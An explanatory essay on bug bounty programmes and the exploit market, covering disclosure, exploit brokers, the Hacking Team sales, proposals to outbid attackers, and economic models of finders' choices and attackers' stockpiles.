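# Paying for security flaws to keep them from attackers: bug bounties and the exploit market in software and AI

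## Software flaws, exploits and who buys them

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in a product and report them to someone who can fix them. Software companies run most of these programmes, and some AI companies now run them for their models too. Intelligence agencies, police forces, the firms that supply both, and criminals also seek to buy flaws, but they want them left unfixed. Whoever finds a flaw can therefore choose between these buyers and a bounty. Bounties have other uses, such as testing software fairly cheaply, but much of the public case for them rests on the idea that a decent legal offer keeps flaws out of attackers' hands.

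### How a flaw gets fixed, and how a sale prevents it

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. For example, a program might copy an incoming message into memory without checking its length, so that a stranger can run commands on the machine by sending a message that is too long. An exploit is the working code or technique that uses a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit, because nobody finds them or can do anything useful with them. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about and has therefore had zero days to fix. People also use the term for an exploit that uses such a vulnerability.

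Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the software that lets a company's staff log in from home. CERT/CC, a centre that helps finders and makers deal with one another, sets out what should happen next in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder and the maker work out a fix before the public hears of the flaw. The finder sends a report, and the maker's staff triage it, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. They write and test a fix, then publish it with a notice explaining the problem. Finally, customers install the fix. Remediation, which means writing a fix and getting it installed on the systems at risk, therefore depends on both the maker and its customers, who may have other priorities.

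That last step can take long enough for attackers to exploit the flaw. Ivanti, which makes remote-access software of this kind, released a fix for one severe flaw on 11 February 2025. A hacking group began attacking through the same flaw about a month later, in mid-March, according to *Edge Under Siege* from TrendAI, the business arm of the security company Trend Micro.

A sale can end the sequence much earlier, before anyone reports the flaw. On 2 January 2014 Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold an exploit for Adobe's Flash Player, then a common browser add-on, to Hacking Team, an Italian company that supplied governments with surveillance software. The price was $40,000. Outsiders know about the deal only because an intruder leaked Hacking Team's emails in 2015 and the security researcher Tsyrklevich (2015) analysed them supplier by supplier in *Hacking Team*. Toropov had already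 sold the company a very similar Flash exploit, and its staff worried that when Adobe fixed one flaw it would notice the other. He told them that in his experience Adobe never did. Adobe fixed the flaw behind the earlier exploit in April 2015 but missed the other, which stayed open until the leak that July, eighteen months after the sale.

Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reports that criminals added a Flash exploit from the Hacking Team leak to their exploit kits, ready-made packages that try a range of attacks on people who visit a web page. Adobe then issued an update. In eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*, Kymberlee Price of the bounty platform Bugcrowd described exploits that had gone from limited to extensive use.

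Toropov knew the legal route, having reported dozens of flaws since 2011 to two programmes that pass such reports on to makers. Brian Gorenc, who ran one of them, the Zero Day Initiative, said it had bought every flaw Toropov submitted, according to The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018). Tsyrklevich noticed that Toropov's public reports dropped steeply towards the end of 2013, about when he approached Hacking Team. The timing suggests that he changed customers, but it cannot show why, or whether a larger bounty would have kept him.

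### What each kind of buyer wants

The maker of a product, or a bounty programme acting for it, buys information. A good report explains the flaw, says how to reproduce it and often includes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the problem is real. The demonstration does not have to work every time or escape notice, and makers would rather the finder stopped early. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, advises makers to limit finders to the least exploitation that will confirm a flaw. The agencies also want makers to offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against finders who keep to the stated rules.

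A maker can do all of that without paying anyone, but a bounty program also pays people for the flaws they report. Bounty platforms reward the first person to submit a given flaw, so someone who submits it second may get nothing for equally good work. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) compares this arrangement to a tournament.

Governments buy a way into somebody's phone or network. Some deal with finders directly, but many rely on contractors and exploit brokers, firms that buy exploits from finders and resell them, mostly to governments and their suppliers. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, drew on interviews with about thirty people in and around this trade, including founders of companies that sell exploits and former intelligence officials. Her interviewees reckoned that an exploit for a widely used product may take six to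 eighteen months of full-time work. (They were speaking in the winter of 2024–25, before AI made flaws cheap to find, so the figure may well be lower now.)

Most of the questions that take up those months do not arise for a bounty report. They include whether the exploit works on every version of the target or just one, how often it fails, and whether a failure leaves traces that could alert the victim. Government buyers may insist on reliability tests, which give the target's maker more time to find and fix the flaw. An attacker also usually needs more than one exploit, because modern systems isolate their parts from one another. The attacker may need one exploit to run code inside a browser, another to escape the browser's confinement, and a third to take control of the device. Exploits joined in this way form an exploit chain. A company that has built most of a chain may go to a broker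 for the missing exploit.

These customers also pay for exclusivity, because the more people who hold an exploit, the more likely someone is to notice it in use, and a maker who learns of the flaw can fix it. According to Halcyon's *Russian Operation Zero (OpZero) Specializes in Acquiring Zero-Day Exploits*, the Russian broker Operation Zero takes only fully working exploits that nobody has sold before and rejects proof-of-concept code. It would therefore reject a report that was only good enough to earn a bounty. No seller can guarantee exclusivity, however, because two parties sometimes find the same vulnerability independently (rediscovery). DeSombre Bernsen describes this as increasingly common and says it erodes trust, since a buyer who finds a supposedly exclusive exploit elsewhere has only the seller's word that it was a coincidence.

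Criminals buy whatever makes money, which often isn't a zero-day. Riehle (2025), in *Cybercrime Forums “Cracked” and “Nulled” Taken Down*, reports that these two large forums, which police took down in January 2025, dealt in stolen data, malware and hacking tools. Some zero-days have reached criminals in bundles. Loeb (2016), in *New Zero-Day Exploit Hits the Malware Market*, counts four that the operators of the Angler kit introduced in 2015. He also mentions sales of single exploits, which were awkward because the parties feared being cheated. Public evidence on criminals' zero-day purchases is thin and mostly a decade old. It is clearer that criminals can manage with publicly known flaws. Zrahia points out that once a maker releases a fix, reporting the flaw is no longer worth anything, but criminals still pay for an exploit for it as long as people keep running old versions.

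Writers on the subject call these three trades the white, grey and black markets. The labels describe legality and are a poor guide to harm. Hacking Team sold its software to governments, and in 2012 Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, reported that the software had been used to repress activists in the United Arab Emirates. A person who finds a zero-day and sells it on the grey market does not necessarily know who will use it, because middlemen sell to other middlemen, DeSombre Bernsen told Lawfare. A grey-market sale occasionally leads to a repair. When the US government buys an individual vulnerability, officials from several agencies weigh whether to keep it for spying and policing or tell the software's maker.

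### Why the prices do not compare

In 2016 Apple's new, invitation-only bounty paid up to $200,000 for a flaw in the iPhone's software. The Hacker News pointed out that Zerodium, a broker, was offering $1.5 million, more than seven times as much. People often make such comparisons when arguing about bounties, usually to show that defenders can't hope to match what other buyers pay.

Part of the gap is real. TrendAI, which runs the Zero Day Initiative and so competes with brokers for the same finders, says openly that brokers pay a premium because the flaw stays secret and usable as a weapon. But the two sums buy different things, and the terms differ too. Bounty buyers pay up front, Gorenc told the 2018 conference that The Register covered, while brokers typically pay half at once, a quarter after thirty days and the last quarter thirty days later, provided nobody has discovered the flaw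 in the meantime. If the chance that the flaw goes undiscovered for a month is *s*, then an offer of price *P* on those terms is worth, on average,

*P* × (0.5 + 0.25*s* + 0.25*s*²).

A finder who sees a one-in-five chance each month that the flaw will be discovered should value a $100,000 offer at $86,000. A seller who provides a warranty can lose more than that $14,000 difference. In April 2015 Toropov sold Hacking Team a third Flash exploit for $39,000. Adobe fixed the flaw within a month, and he supplied another exploit free of charge.

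A finder can normally collect a bounty on a given flaw only once, but can sell an exploit to several buyers if the sales are non-exclusive. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one, so he could earn more from non-exclusive sales if he found four buyers. Another broker gave a smaller discount, offering a Firefox exploit for $105,000 exclusively or $84,000 non-exclusively.

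Sellers may also receive less than the advertised price, or nothing at all. Hacking Team bargained one Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000 and then, as far as the emails show, did not buy it. Tsyrklevich warns that many of the exploits in brokers' catalogues never sell. Middlemen widen the gap between what the customer pays and what the finder receives. A former official of the White House cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a finder who does not know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that it could cost $750,000 to $1 million by the time it reaches a customer.

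A finder is therefore choosing between a report that could be sent this week and a tool that may take months more work, may not sell, and may stop paying the day somebody else reports the flaw. The broker's offer can still be the better one, but its advantage is smaller than the headline figures suggest, and it may disappear if the flaw would need long development.

### How the market grew

Regular programmes for buying flaws began in the early 2000s, when the security firm iDefense started paying outsiders for reports. Such firms usually paid at most about $10,000, while government agencies were rumoured to pay $50,000 or more. The researcher Charlie Miller reported that in 2005 he found an exploitable flaw in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, asked $80,000 for it, and settled for $50,000 from a government agency that never told him how it would use the flaw.

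TippingPoint, a division of the network company 3Com, started the Zero Day Initiative in July 2005. The initiative buys flaws in other companies' products, reports them to the makers, and uses what it learns to protect its customers while they wait for a fix. It now belongs to Trend Micro. In 2016, the initiative was the largest outside supplier of flaws to both Microsoft and Adobe.

In July 2007 a Swiss company called WabiSabiLabi launched an open auction for security flaws. Its founders complained that ethical disclosure had come to mean giving research away, and promised finders a fair price. The site would check each flaw, screen the bidders and publish just enough detail to attract them. This was difficult because too detailed a description would let readers work out the flaw without buying it. By the end of September finders had submitted 128 vulnerabilities, of which eight had sold,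 and none of the fifteen then on offer had received a bid. A year later the company's co-founder Roberto Preatoni conceded that very few buyers had seen the point of the site, although finders had.

Until about 2010, software makers mostly refused to pay people who reported flaws. Google then began paying for flaws reported in its Chrome browser, and later in its websites. Facebook followed in 2011, Microsoft in 2013 and Apple in 2016.

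The founders of the French exploit firm Vupen launched the exploit broker Zerodium in July 2015. It was the first company to publish a full price list for zero-days. In 2016 it tripled its standing offer for an iPhone exploit from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and by 2019 it was advertising $2.5 million for an Android exploit. In January 2025 Zerodium replaced its website with a single page containing an encryption key, and it ceased trading that year. Other brokers still publish price lists, some with higher offers.

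In 2007 David Dewey, who managed a team in IBM's security research group, said that buying flaws was a false economy even when the buyer meant to report them. He thought that people willing to sell to the highest bidder would always do so and that people with principles would report flaws anyway, so a bounty could sway only those in between. It is still unclear how many people that is. HackerOne, a large bounty platform, had about 600,000 registered users in 2020. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees guessed that a few thousand people in the world can find zero-days and write exploits for them, and that the number who could learn to do it well is in the low hundreds.

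People disagree about whether legal, well-paid ways of reporting flaws shrink the supply of exploits to malicious buyers by leading people who would have sold to attackers to report to defenders instead. One view fully accepts this claim and calls for defenders to outbid attackers. Another is that rewards help up to a point, after which the money does more good in tools for finding and fixing flaws. A third approach is to restrict the exploit trade itself. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) maps the brokers and resellers who connect finders to governments, to inform such restrictions.

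## The argument for outbidding attackers

The argument for outbidding attackers rests on how much each side can afford to pay for a flaw. Frei and Artes (2013), in *International Vulnerability Purchase Program*, a paper for the security research company NSS Labs, pointed out that a criminal cannot sensibly pay more for a flaw than it will bring in. Defenders can pay up to the losses that a fix would prevent. Those losses are usually far larger than the criminal's takings, and Frei and Artes estimated that they differ by orders of magnitude. A thief might make a few thousand dollars from a break-in that leaves the victim with weeks of repairs. If defenders pooled their money, they could outbid criminals for every flaw and still spend less than they would otherwise lose.

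This reasoning applies better to thieves than to intelligence agencies. An agency does not buy an exploit to make a profit, so expected earnings do not limit its bid. Advocates of generous payment reply that a bounty can hurt an attacker even when the attacker offers more.

### Four ways a bounty can hurt an attacker

Outbidding attackers works most directly through diversion, in which a finder who would have sold a flaw to an attacker reports it instead. This requires finders whom money can sway and an offer that reaches them before they sell. A bounty paid to someone who would have reported the flaw anyway diverts nothing, though the report may still be useful. The programme usually can't tell which finders would have sold, so it has to pay both groups.

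Generous rewards may also recruit finders who would otherwise not look for flaws. Frei and Artes expected higher rewards to draw more researchers, who would find more flaws in the short run and push makers to write better code in the long run. For recruitment to work, capable people must be willing to do the work for money, and makers must have enough staff to handle their reports. The recruits must also look for the kinds of flaws attackers use, because reporting a hundred minor website flaws does not hinder an agency that breaks into phones.

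Bounties can deplete attackers' supply of flaws even if no one who sells to attackers starts selling to makers instead. When makers fix a reported flaw, attackers who already held it lose it. This can work even against a state that employs its own finders and never buys flaws. But bounty hunters have to find some of the same flaws that attackers hold, which depends on how often different people discover the same flaw, and customers have to install the fixes.

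Finally, a good legal offer can raise attackers' costs. A finder who could earn $200,000 from a bounty will want more than that, after expenses, to sell to a broker. Frei and Rochford (2021), in *The Case for a Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort*, expected generous public prices to make zero-days more expensive for both criminals and states. Higher prices keep out only attackers who have limited budgets and buy from people who could take the legal offer. A rich buyer can pay more, and the higher broker prices might then attract new people to develop exploits for attackers.

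### The finder's choice

Diversion depends on a comparison that an individual finder makes. Someone who judges each option by its average value will report a flaw when

*a* × *B* + *R* > *b* × *P* − *C* − *L* − *M*

On the left, *B* is the bounty, *a* is the chance that the programme pays it, and *R* is the gain to the finder's reputation from the report. On the right, *P* is the broker's price and *b* is the chance of receiving it. The finder then subtracts *C*, the cost of weaponising the flaw (turning it into a reliable exploit), and *L*, the expected legal penalty (the penalty times the chance of suffering it). *M* is the moral cost, the sum the finder would give up to avoid selling to someone who might misuse the exploit.

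Suppose a programme offers $100,000 and pays four times out of five, and that the credit for the report is worth another $20,000 in future work. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A broker offers $500,000, but the finder sees only an even chance of being paid. Weaponising the flaw would take $100,000 of the finder's time, the legal risk is worth $20,000, and the finder would pay $40,000 for a clear conscience. The comparison is then

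0.8 × $100,000 + $20,000 = $100,000 for reporting

0.5 × $500,000 − $160,000 = $90,000 for selling

Reporting is worth $10,000 more than selling, even though the broker's price is five times the bounty. If the broker offers $2 million, selling is worth $840,000, and the bounty must exceed $1.025 million to make reporting worth more. With these odds of payment, the bounty doesn't have to match the broker's price, but it has to rise by 62.5 cents for every extra dollar the broker offers.

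The maker can also change the other terms in the inequality. If it paid for valid reports 95% of the time, the bounty needed to beat the $2 million offer would fall to about $863,000. Safe harbour also helps by removing a legal risk of reporting that the inequality doesn't include.

Defenders get the best value from a bounty that finders know about before they start developing an exploit. A finder who has already built the exploit has spent the $100,000, so that cost no longer counts against selling. The broker's original $500,000 offer is then worth $190,000, and a bounty would have to exceed $212,500 to beat it.

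A bigger bounty can divert only finders who might sell to either side, the group David Dewey of IBM had in mind, and many finders are not in that group. Frei and Artes offered one sign that legal buyers need not match black-market prices. The iDefense programme and the Zero Day Initiative together bought an average of 17% of all the flaws affecting major makers, although they paid considerably less than black-market buyers. This shows that many people will accept less from a legal buyer, but not that any of them had been thinking of selling to an attacker.

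### Geer's plan to buy every flaw and publish it

Geer (2014) suggested in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at the Black Hat security conference, that the US government outbid attackers by openly cornering the world market in vulnerabilities. Geer was then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for the CIA and other US intelligence agencies, but he stressed that he spoke for himself and that none of his proposals was fully formed.

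The government would buy every flaw on offer and make them all public. It would announce, "Show us a competing bid, and we'll give you 10x," according to the text of the talk on Kill Screen.

Geer thought such an offer had become necessary because finding flaws had turned into a job. When it was a hobby people did for bragging rights, anyone who found a good flaw announced it immediately, before somebody else could claim it. Then software makers improved their products, and flaws became too hard to find in one's spare time. People who find flaws for a living don't share them, so a growing proportion of attacks used zero-days.

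Overpaying would draw more people into looking for flaws. Publishing the flaws would make them useless as weapons, including any in foreign stockpiles. Geer added that if the government had a nearly complete inventory of the world's flaws, it would no longer need to spy on its adversaries to learn which ones they held.

He also argued that finders who refuse to sell to Americans would come under pressure to sell. Automation was making flaws easier to find, so a holdout would know that somebody else might soon find the same flaw and sell it to the US government, and would have to sell first. This is a good reason to expect a hoarded flaw to lose its value, but a weaker reason to expect the holdout to sell to the US government, because someone in a hurry could just as well sell to a Russian broker.

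Geer took up the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether flaws are sparse, and said his plan depends on their being so. Fixing one flaw closes a sixth of the ways in if a product has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand. With that many flaws, cornering the market would only leave makers with endless repairs and taxpayers with the bill. Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for his plan to work, and called it the cheapest win defenders would ever get. He allowed that software written by machines might change his analysis, though he could not yet say in which direction.

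How much buying flaws hinders attackers depends on how many flaws the product has. For a rough calculation, suppose that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the government buys 300 of them. If the product has 600 flaws, an attacker's secret flaw has an even chance of being among those bought. If it has 6,000, the chance is 5%. These odds also change whenever the maker adds code, because new code brings new flaws.

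Even if flaws are sparse, the tenfold offer could be abused. A finder could ask a friendly company to bid $100,000 and then collect $1 million from the government. Geer did not explain how officials would tell a genuine bid from a false one. Publishing flaws also puts users at risk, since criminals can attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix, much as they did with the Flash exploit from the Hacking Team leak. Other critics have argued that defenders' payments do harm of their own above a certain level.

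In *Re: Black Hat keynote*, a message to a security mailing list a week after the talk, Lim (2014) liked the idea but asked why only the US government should buy the flaws. The question is fair because a flaw in a widely used product threatens people in every country, so a single government that bought all such flaws would be paying for everyone's protection. Finders who distrust one government might also sell to a different public buyer.

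### Frei's buyer of last resort

Eight months before Geer's talk, Frei and Artes proposed an international programme to buy flaws in any important product, whether or not its maker ran a bounty. The programme would pass each flaw to the maker and publish it once it was fixed or a deadline of perhaps sixty days had passed. Buying all 5,218 flaws published in 2012 at $150,000 each would have cost $783 million, less than 0.3% of the software industry's revenue that year.

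Frei and Rochford updated the proposal in 2021 as a "bug bounty program of last resort". A government or an industry association would run it, and it would cover important software whose makers have no bounty program of their own. It would pay $50,000 for a medium-severity flaw, $150,000 for a high-severity one and $250,000 for a critical one, well above typical bounties. At those prices, buying the flaws published in 2020 in the products of the 500 makers with the most flaws would have cost $1.73 billion. Those flaws made up 81% of the year's total.

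They also worked out what each maker would have paid for the flaws in its own products:

| Maker | Cost of its 2020 flaws | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $159 million | 0.11% |
| Google | $143 million | 0.09% |
| Mozilla | $19 million | 2.29% |
| Canonical | $13 million | 10.92% |
| GitLab | $21 million | 17.50% |
| Debian | $28 million | no revenue |

The best argument for a collective buyer is that some software makers can't afford these prices. Microsoft could pay them easily, but Debian, a volunteer project whose operating system runs on a great many servers, could not. An attacker who can't get into a company through Microsoft's software may get in through Debian's. If each maker funds its own bounty, software whose makers are short of money is left exposed, however much harm its flaws could do.

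Frei and Rochford compared the programme's $1.73 billion cost with worldwide losses to cybercrime, which they put at $1 trillion a year. The programme would pay for itself if it cut those losses by about 0.2%. They acknowledged that estimates of the losses vary enormously, but even at the lowest figure they mentioned, $100 billion, a 1.7% cut would cover the cost. They added that most buyers could afford double the prices or double the number of flaws.

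The programme looks affordable, but the calculation shows little about what it would achieve. It puts a price on flaws that finders disclosed in 2020 without any such programme. According to Frei and Rochford, many of those finders, perhaps most, were unpaid volunteers. Paying them $50,000 or more might be fair, but it would not have kept those flaws from brokers. The benefit has to come from flaws missing from the 2020 list, either because someone sold them in secret or because nobody looked for them. Frei and Rochford also noted that most breaches at a typical company may not involve zero-days, which would limit how far the programme could reduce losses.

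An offer of $250,000 would also be too low to win many auctions for the most valuable exploits. Frei and Rochford relied on depletion to counter attackers whom nobody can outbid. More people would search for flaws, and some would find ones that governments and criminals had already stockpiled. This makes their case stronger than one based on outbidding alone, because it can succeed even if nobody who supplies brokers switches to the programme. But it also requires flaws to be sparse enough, as Geer's does, and Frei and Rochford, like Geer, said only that they believed this to be true.

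They left open who would run the programme, how to fund and enforce it, and how to measure its success. Frei (2024), in *Markets for digital security vulnerabilities*, a talk to an OECD working party, proposed a national or regional version centred on critical industries such as energy and transport. It would cover the organisations that run these services as well as the products they use. Frei noted that Microsoft was paying $16.6 million a year in bounties, or 0.0064% of its revenue, and he thought makers could afford to pay far more.

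Zrahia compared government purchases of zero-days with government support for ordinary bounty programmes and preferred supporting bounties. Purchases can secure flaws of exceptional quality, but a single flaw may be extremely expensive, and finders without connections may struggle to reach the buyer. Bounty platforms let almost anyone submit a report. Zrahia acknowledges that the ratings are judgements, and governments can pursue both policies at once. The comparison also raises a problem of trust that Geer did not address, since a government that buys a flaw may be tempted to keep it for itself.

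### How much a profit-seeking maker would pay

Geer and Frei asked what society should be willing to pay. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) worked out what a software maker would pay if it cared only about its own profit. They used game theory, which studies how people act when the outcome depends on what others do.

In their model the maker first picks a release date and a bounty. A severe flaw remains in the released product with probability *K*. Then *n* expert ethical hackers and *m* malicious ones decide how hard to search for it, and only the first to find it gains anything. An ethical hacker who wins receives the bounty *p* and a reputational reward *r*. A malicious hacker who wins gains *W*, which may come from ransom, stolen data or selling the exploit, and the maker loses *T*. Each further bit of effort costs more than the last. The numbers *c*₁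 for ethical hackers and *c*₂ for malicious ones measure how costly effort is to each side. (Less skilled hackers search for minor flaws in a separate part of the model.)

Before the maker offers any bounty, the attackers' net advantage is

*A* = *W*/*c*₂ − *r*/*c*₁

In words, this is what a malicious hacker stands to gain minus what an ethical one gains in reputation, with each adjusted for the cost of effort. The bounty that maximises the maker's profit is

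*p* = ½ [*T* + (*c*₁/*c*₂)*W* − *r*] − ½ *c*₁(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1)/(*mK*)

The best bounty rises with the damage an attack would do to the maker and with the attacker's gain. It falls as reputation becomes more valuable, since recognition can partly replace cash. If effort costs both sides the same, the maker should add fifty cents to the bounty for every extra dollar an attacker could make.

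A maker can profit from a bounty even if it is far below the attacker's reward and attackers still usually find the flaw first. In an invented example, each side has two hackers, and there is an even chance that a severe flaw remains. In arbitrary units of money, an attack costs the maker 20 and earns the attacker 12, reputation is worth 2, and both effort costs are 2. The best bounty is then 3, a quarter of what the attacker would make. It raises the chance that an ethical hacker finds the flaw first from 29% to 35%.

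Gal-Or and colleagues found that the advantage *A* must lie between two limits for the maker to offer a bounty while ethical hackers and attackers both have some chance of winning. If *A* is too small, either reputation alone draws enough effort that the maker sees no point in paying, or ethical hackers do so well that attackers have no chance, which is not a reason to withhold a bounty.

The upper limit is

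(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1)/(*mK*) + *T*/*c*₁

At that point the best bounty would equal the maker's entire loss from an attack, and ethical hackers would still have no chance of finding the flaw first. But the upper limit on *A* lies outside the range in which the model works, so the model does not show that bounties are pointless against a rich enough attacker. The model measures effort on a scale from 0 to 1, and its formula for each attacker's effort, *KW*/(*c*₂(*n* + *m*)), reaches 1 before *A* reaches the limit whenever at least one expert ethical hacker is searching.

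The model's largest omission for the outbidding argument is hackers who could change sides. It treats hackers as ethical or malicious from the start, and Gal-Or and colleagues leave those who could become either to future work. In the model, a bounty makes ethical hackers search harder, so they find more flaws before malicious hackers do. In an extension, a higher bounty can also attract more skilled ethical hackers. These forms of recruitment suggest that a bounty could be worthwhile even if it never diverted anyone from attacking.

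The race model also fits some attackers better than others. Gal-Or and colleagues justify having a single winner partly by arguing that an attack often alerts the maker, which then fixes the flaw. That is plausible for ransomware, but a spy who uses an exploit quietly against a few people may keep it for years, and a later bounty report could still lead the maker to fix the flaw. The model omits this benefit because it doesn't include stockpiled exploits. It also counts users' losses only where they cost the maker money, which is a reason to think the maker's preferred bounty is too low for society.

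One of its results counts against bounties. A maker with a bounty releases its product earlier, because outsiders will help find what its own testers missed, so users receive software with more flaws. Gal-Or and colleagues caution that this may not happen in practice, particularly where a maker is slow to check reports and install fixes. Still, a programme meant to shrink the supply of flaws could add to it if managers treat the bounty as a substitute for testing.

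### Whether bounties train future sellers

Recruiting bounty hunters may also create future exploit sellers, because people who learn to find flaws this way acquire most of the skills needed to make exploits. In the finder's inequality, practice reduces the cost of weaponising a flaw and improves the chance that a broker will pay. Vitaliy Toropov had been reporting flaws to legal programmes for about two years before he approached Hacking Team.

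There is larger-scale evidence from China. Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, found that Chinese researchers supplied 27% of the flaws reported to the bounty programmes of Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023. A handful of people accounted for much of that. Yuki Chen of the security company Cyber Kunlun topped Microsoft's worldwide ranking of researchers three years in a row. Cyber Kunlun is also one of 29 companies in the top tier of suppliers to a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. Tencent and Qihoo 360, whose teams had earlier led the Chinese contributions, are in the same tier.

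Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required organisations doing business in the country to report any zero-day to the authorities within 48 hours. When an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used worldwide, to the organisation maintaining that software, the authorities penalised the company for not telling them. Benincasa thinks Chinese intelligence probably examines the findings of the country's best bounty hunters for flaws it can use.

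This is a serious problem for bounties, but it differs from the problem of training people who then sell elsewhere. These researchers do report the flaws they find to the makers, who can fix them. The state also gets a copy through the researchers' employers and the law, without having to outbid anyone. The finder's inequality assumes a choice between reporting and selling, but here the same flaw can reach both the maker and the state. If Western companies stopped paying Chinese researchers, the Chinese government could still demand their findings, and the makers might no longer receive them.

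It is also doubtful that Western prize money keeps these skills alive. Chinese teams won nearly 80% of the prizes in 2017 at Pwn2Own, a leading hacking contest in Canada, and foreign contests may well have helped them develop. By 2018 the Chinese government had barred its researchers from such contests abroad, and a domestic one, the Tianfu Cup, opened that November. The skills survived the ban, and in 2021 participants in the Tianfu Cup demonstrated thirty successful exploits against major American products.

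Toropov is closer to what the objection describes, and there are surely others like him. Whether the harm they do outweighs the benefits of recruitment depends on how many of the flaws that recruits report would otherwise have reached an attacker. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a programme attracts a hundred new finders who report ten serious flaws each, and that one of them later sells three exploits. Counting every flaw equally, the programme has done more good than harm if attackers would have found and used more than three of the thousand reported flaws. If they would have used none of them, the one defector is enough to make the programme harmful on balance.

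## The argument for limited rewards and better tools

Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounties in 2013 and now runs the consultancy Luta Security, has argued for more than a decade that bounties help but that defenders cannot outbid other buyers. She thinks bounties above some level draw developers and testers away from jobs preventing and fixing flaws. She would keep rewards below that level, pay for better ways of finding flaws, and buy flaws when nobody else wants them.

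### The price ceiling

Moussouris set out the argument in HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* in 2015, when she was the bounty platform's chief policy officer. Its premise is that offensive buyers, above all governments, can outspend defenders. Moussouris rejects Frei and Artes's proposal to base what defenders pay on the losses that a fix would prevent. At a 2018 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-656*, she said that the price of a flaw should not track the harm it could do, and called even a six-figure bounty more of a "token of appreciation". She would limit bounties because of their effect on the labour market, where a maker that pays what a flaw could cost its victims may lose the staff it needs to fix it.

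If a public buyer offered six figures for every flaw, as she took Geer to be proposing, a good tester could earn more than a salary by selling only a couple a year. Such a tester can write fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until it breaks, and can tell which of the resulting crashes an attacker could use. If enough testers left their jobs, nobody would remain to fix the flaws. Young software would suffer most, because its flaws are easy to find. Defenders therefore have a limit on what they can pay for flaws, and only offensive buyers can exceed it.

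Offensive buyers already pay such prices without drawing employees away from software companies en masse. Moussouris says this is because people who sell to a government cannot talk about their discoveries, and because many finders care which side they are helping. An open bounty has neither drawback, so the same sum would attract far more people.

In Fortune's *Apple has a million dollar bug problem* (2019), Moussouris gave the example of an Apple researcher who had found four flaws for which Apple would have paid an outsider $200,000 each. The researcher asked for a bonus, but the manager replied that the salary was for finding flaws. Moussouris had faced a similar problem at Microsoft when she set a $100,000 reward.

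The ceiling is not a single figure, since it depends on how many flaws a person can find. Say a job is worth *S* a year, counting benefits and security, and its holder could find *k* qualifying flaws a year and get paid for a share *a* of them. Bounty hunting then pays better when the bounty exceeds

*S* / (*a* × *k*)

Suppose someone has a job worth $300,000 a year, and a bounty programme pays for half of the flaws they report (both figures are invented). If they find ten flaws a year, they should consider quitting once the bounty passes $60,000, but if they find one every two years, it would have to pass $1.2 million. A maker can therefore offer a large bounty for something rare without tempting people to leave their jobs, as Moussouris told the senators. She thought Microsoft's $100,000 bounty was safe because it paid for a new attack technique, which hardly anyone could hope to produce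 regularly.

The security architect Alex Ionescu put the bounty that would tempt American staff to leave their jobs much higher than she did. In CyberScoop's *The bug bounty market has some flaws of its own*, he pointed out that makers rarely pay the advertised maximum, and that a finder may work for months or years and still be beaten to the flaw. He guessed that bounties would have to reach $500,000 to $1 million before highly skilled programmers in the US would reconsider employment. He worried more about countries where $5,000 or $10,000 might equal a developer's yearly pay. Many small rewards could draw people out of software development there, and capping the largest ones would not prevent that.

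### A model of the attackers' stockpile

If higher prices do little to keep flaws from attackers, defenders need other defences. Moussouris looked for them with Michael Siegel and James Houghton of MIT and Ryan Ellis of Harvard. They built what they called the first system dynamics model of the zero-day market, although *Refinement of Supply and Demand Model for Vulnerability Black Market* had already applied this kind of modelling to illegal trading. Facebook funded the research and HackerOne published the results. Both had an interest in the outcome, since Facebook and HackerOne's customers pay bounties and neither company would welcome a finding that bounties must match attackers' prices. HackerOne had less reason to welcome the finding that bounties are not the most efficient defence.

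A system dynamics model tracks quantities, called stocks, that build up and drain away like water in a bath. The rates at which they fill and empty are called flows. The modeller specifies how each flow depends on the stocks, and a computer calculates how the stocks change over time. The method suits problems in which effects feed back on their causes. For instance, recruiting finders this year changes how many flaws are left to find next year.

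Moussouris and Siegel's slides for the 2015 RSA security conference, also titled *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, show four main stocks: undiscovered flaws, the attackers' stockpile, the attackers' capability and the defenders' capability. When attackers discover a flaw, it moves from the undiscovered stock to the stockpile. Patching removes flaws from both. Each side gains capability by recruiting and learning, and loses it as people leave and skills go out of date. A later poster by Houghton and Siegel, *Increasing Security in a Resilient Energy Delivery Infrastructure*, describes the typical bug finder as improving for one to three years, peaking, and dropping out little more than a year later.

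In simplified form, the stockpile changes each month by

flaws that attackers newly find − stockpiled flaws that defenders also find and fix

The second term depends on how often the two sides find the same flaws, which the team called discovery correlation. The overlap is fairly large in young software because some flaws are easy and both sides find them. Once a maker has fixed those, the two sides search among harder flaws and find the same ones less often.

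With the team's parameters, the simulation produced an overlap of 9% for a young product and 0.8% for a hardened one. These figures are not measurements of real stockpiles, and the slides do not make clear what total the percentages refer to. If it is the attackers' stockpile, attackers holding 1,000 flaws in a product would lose 90 of them if the product were young and 8 if it were hardened.

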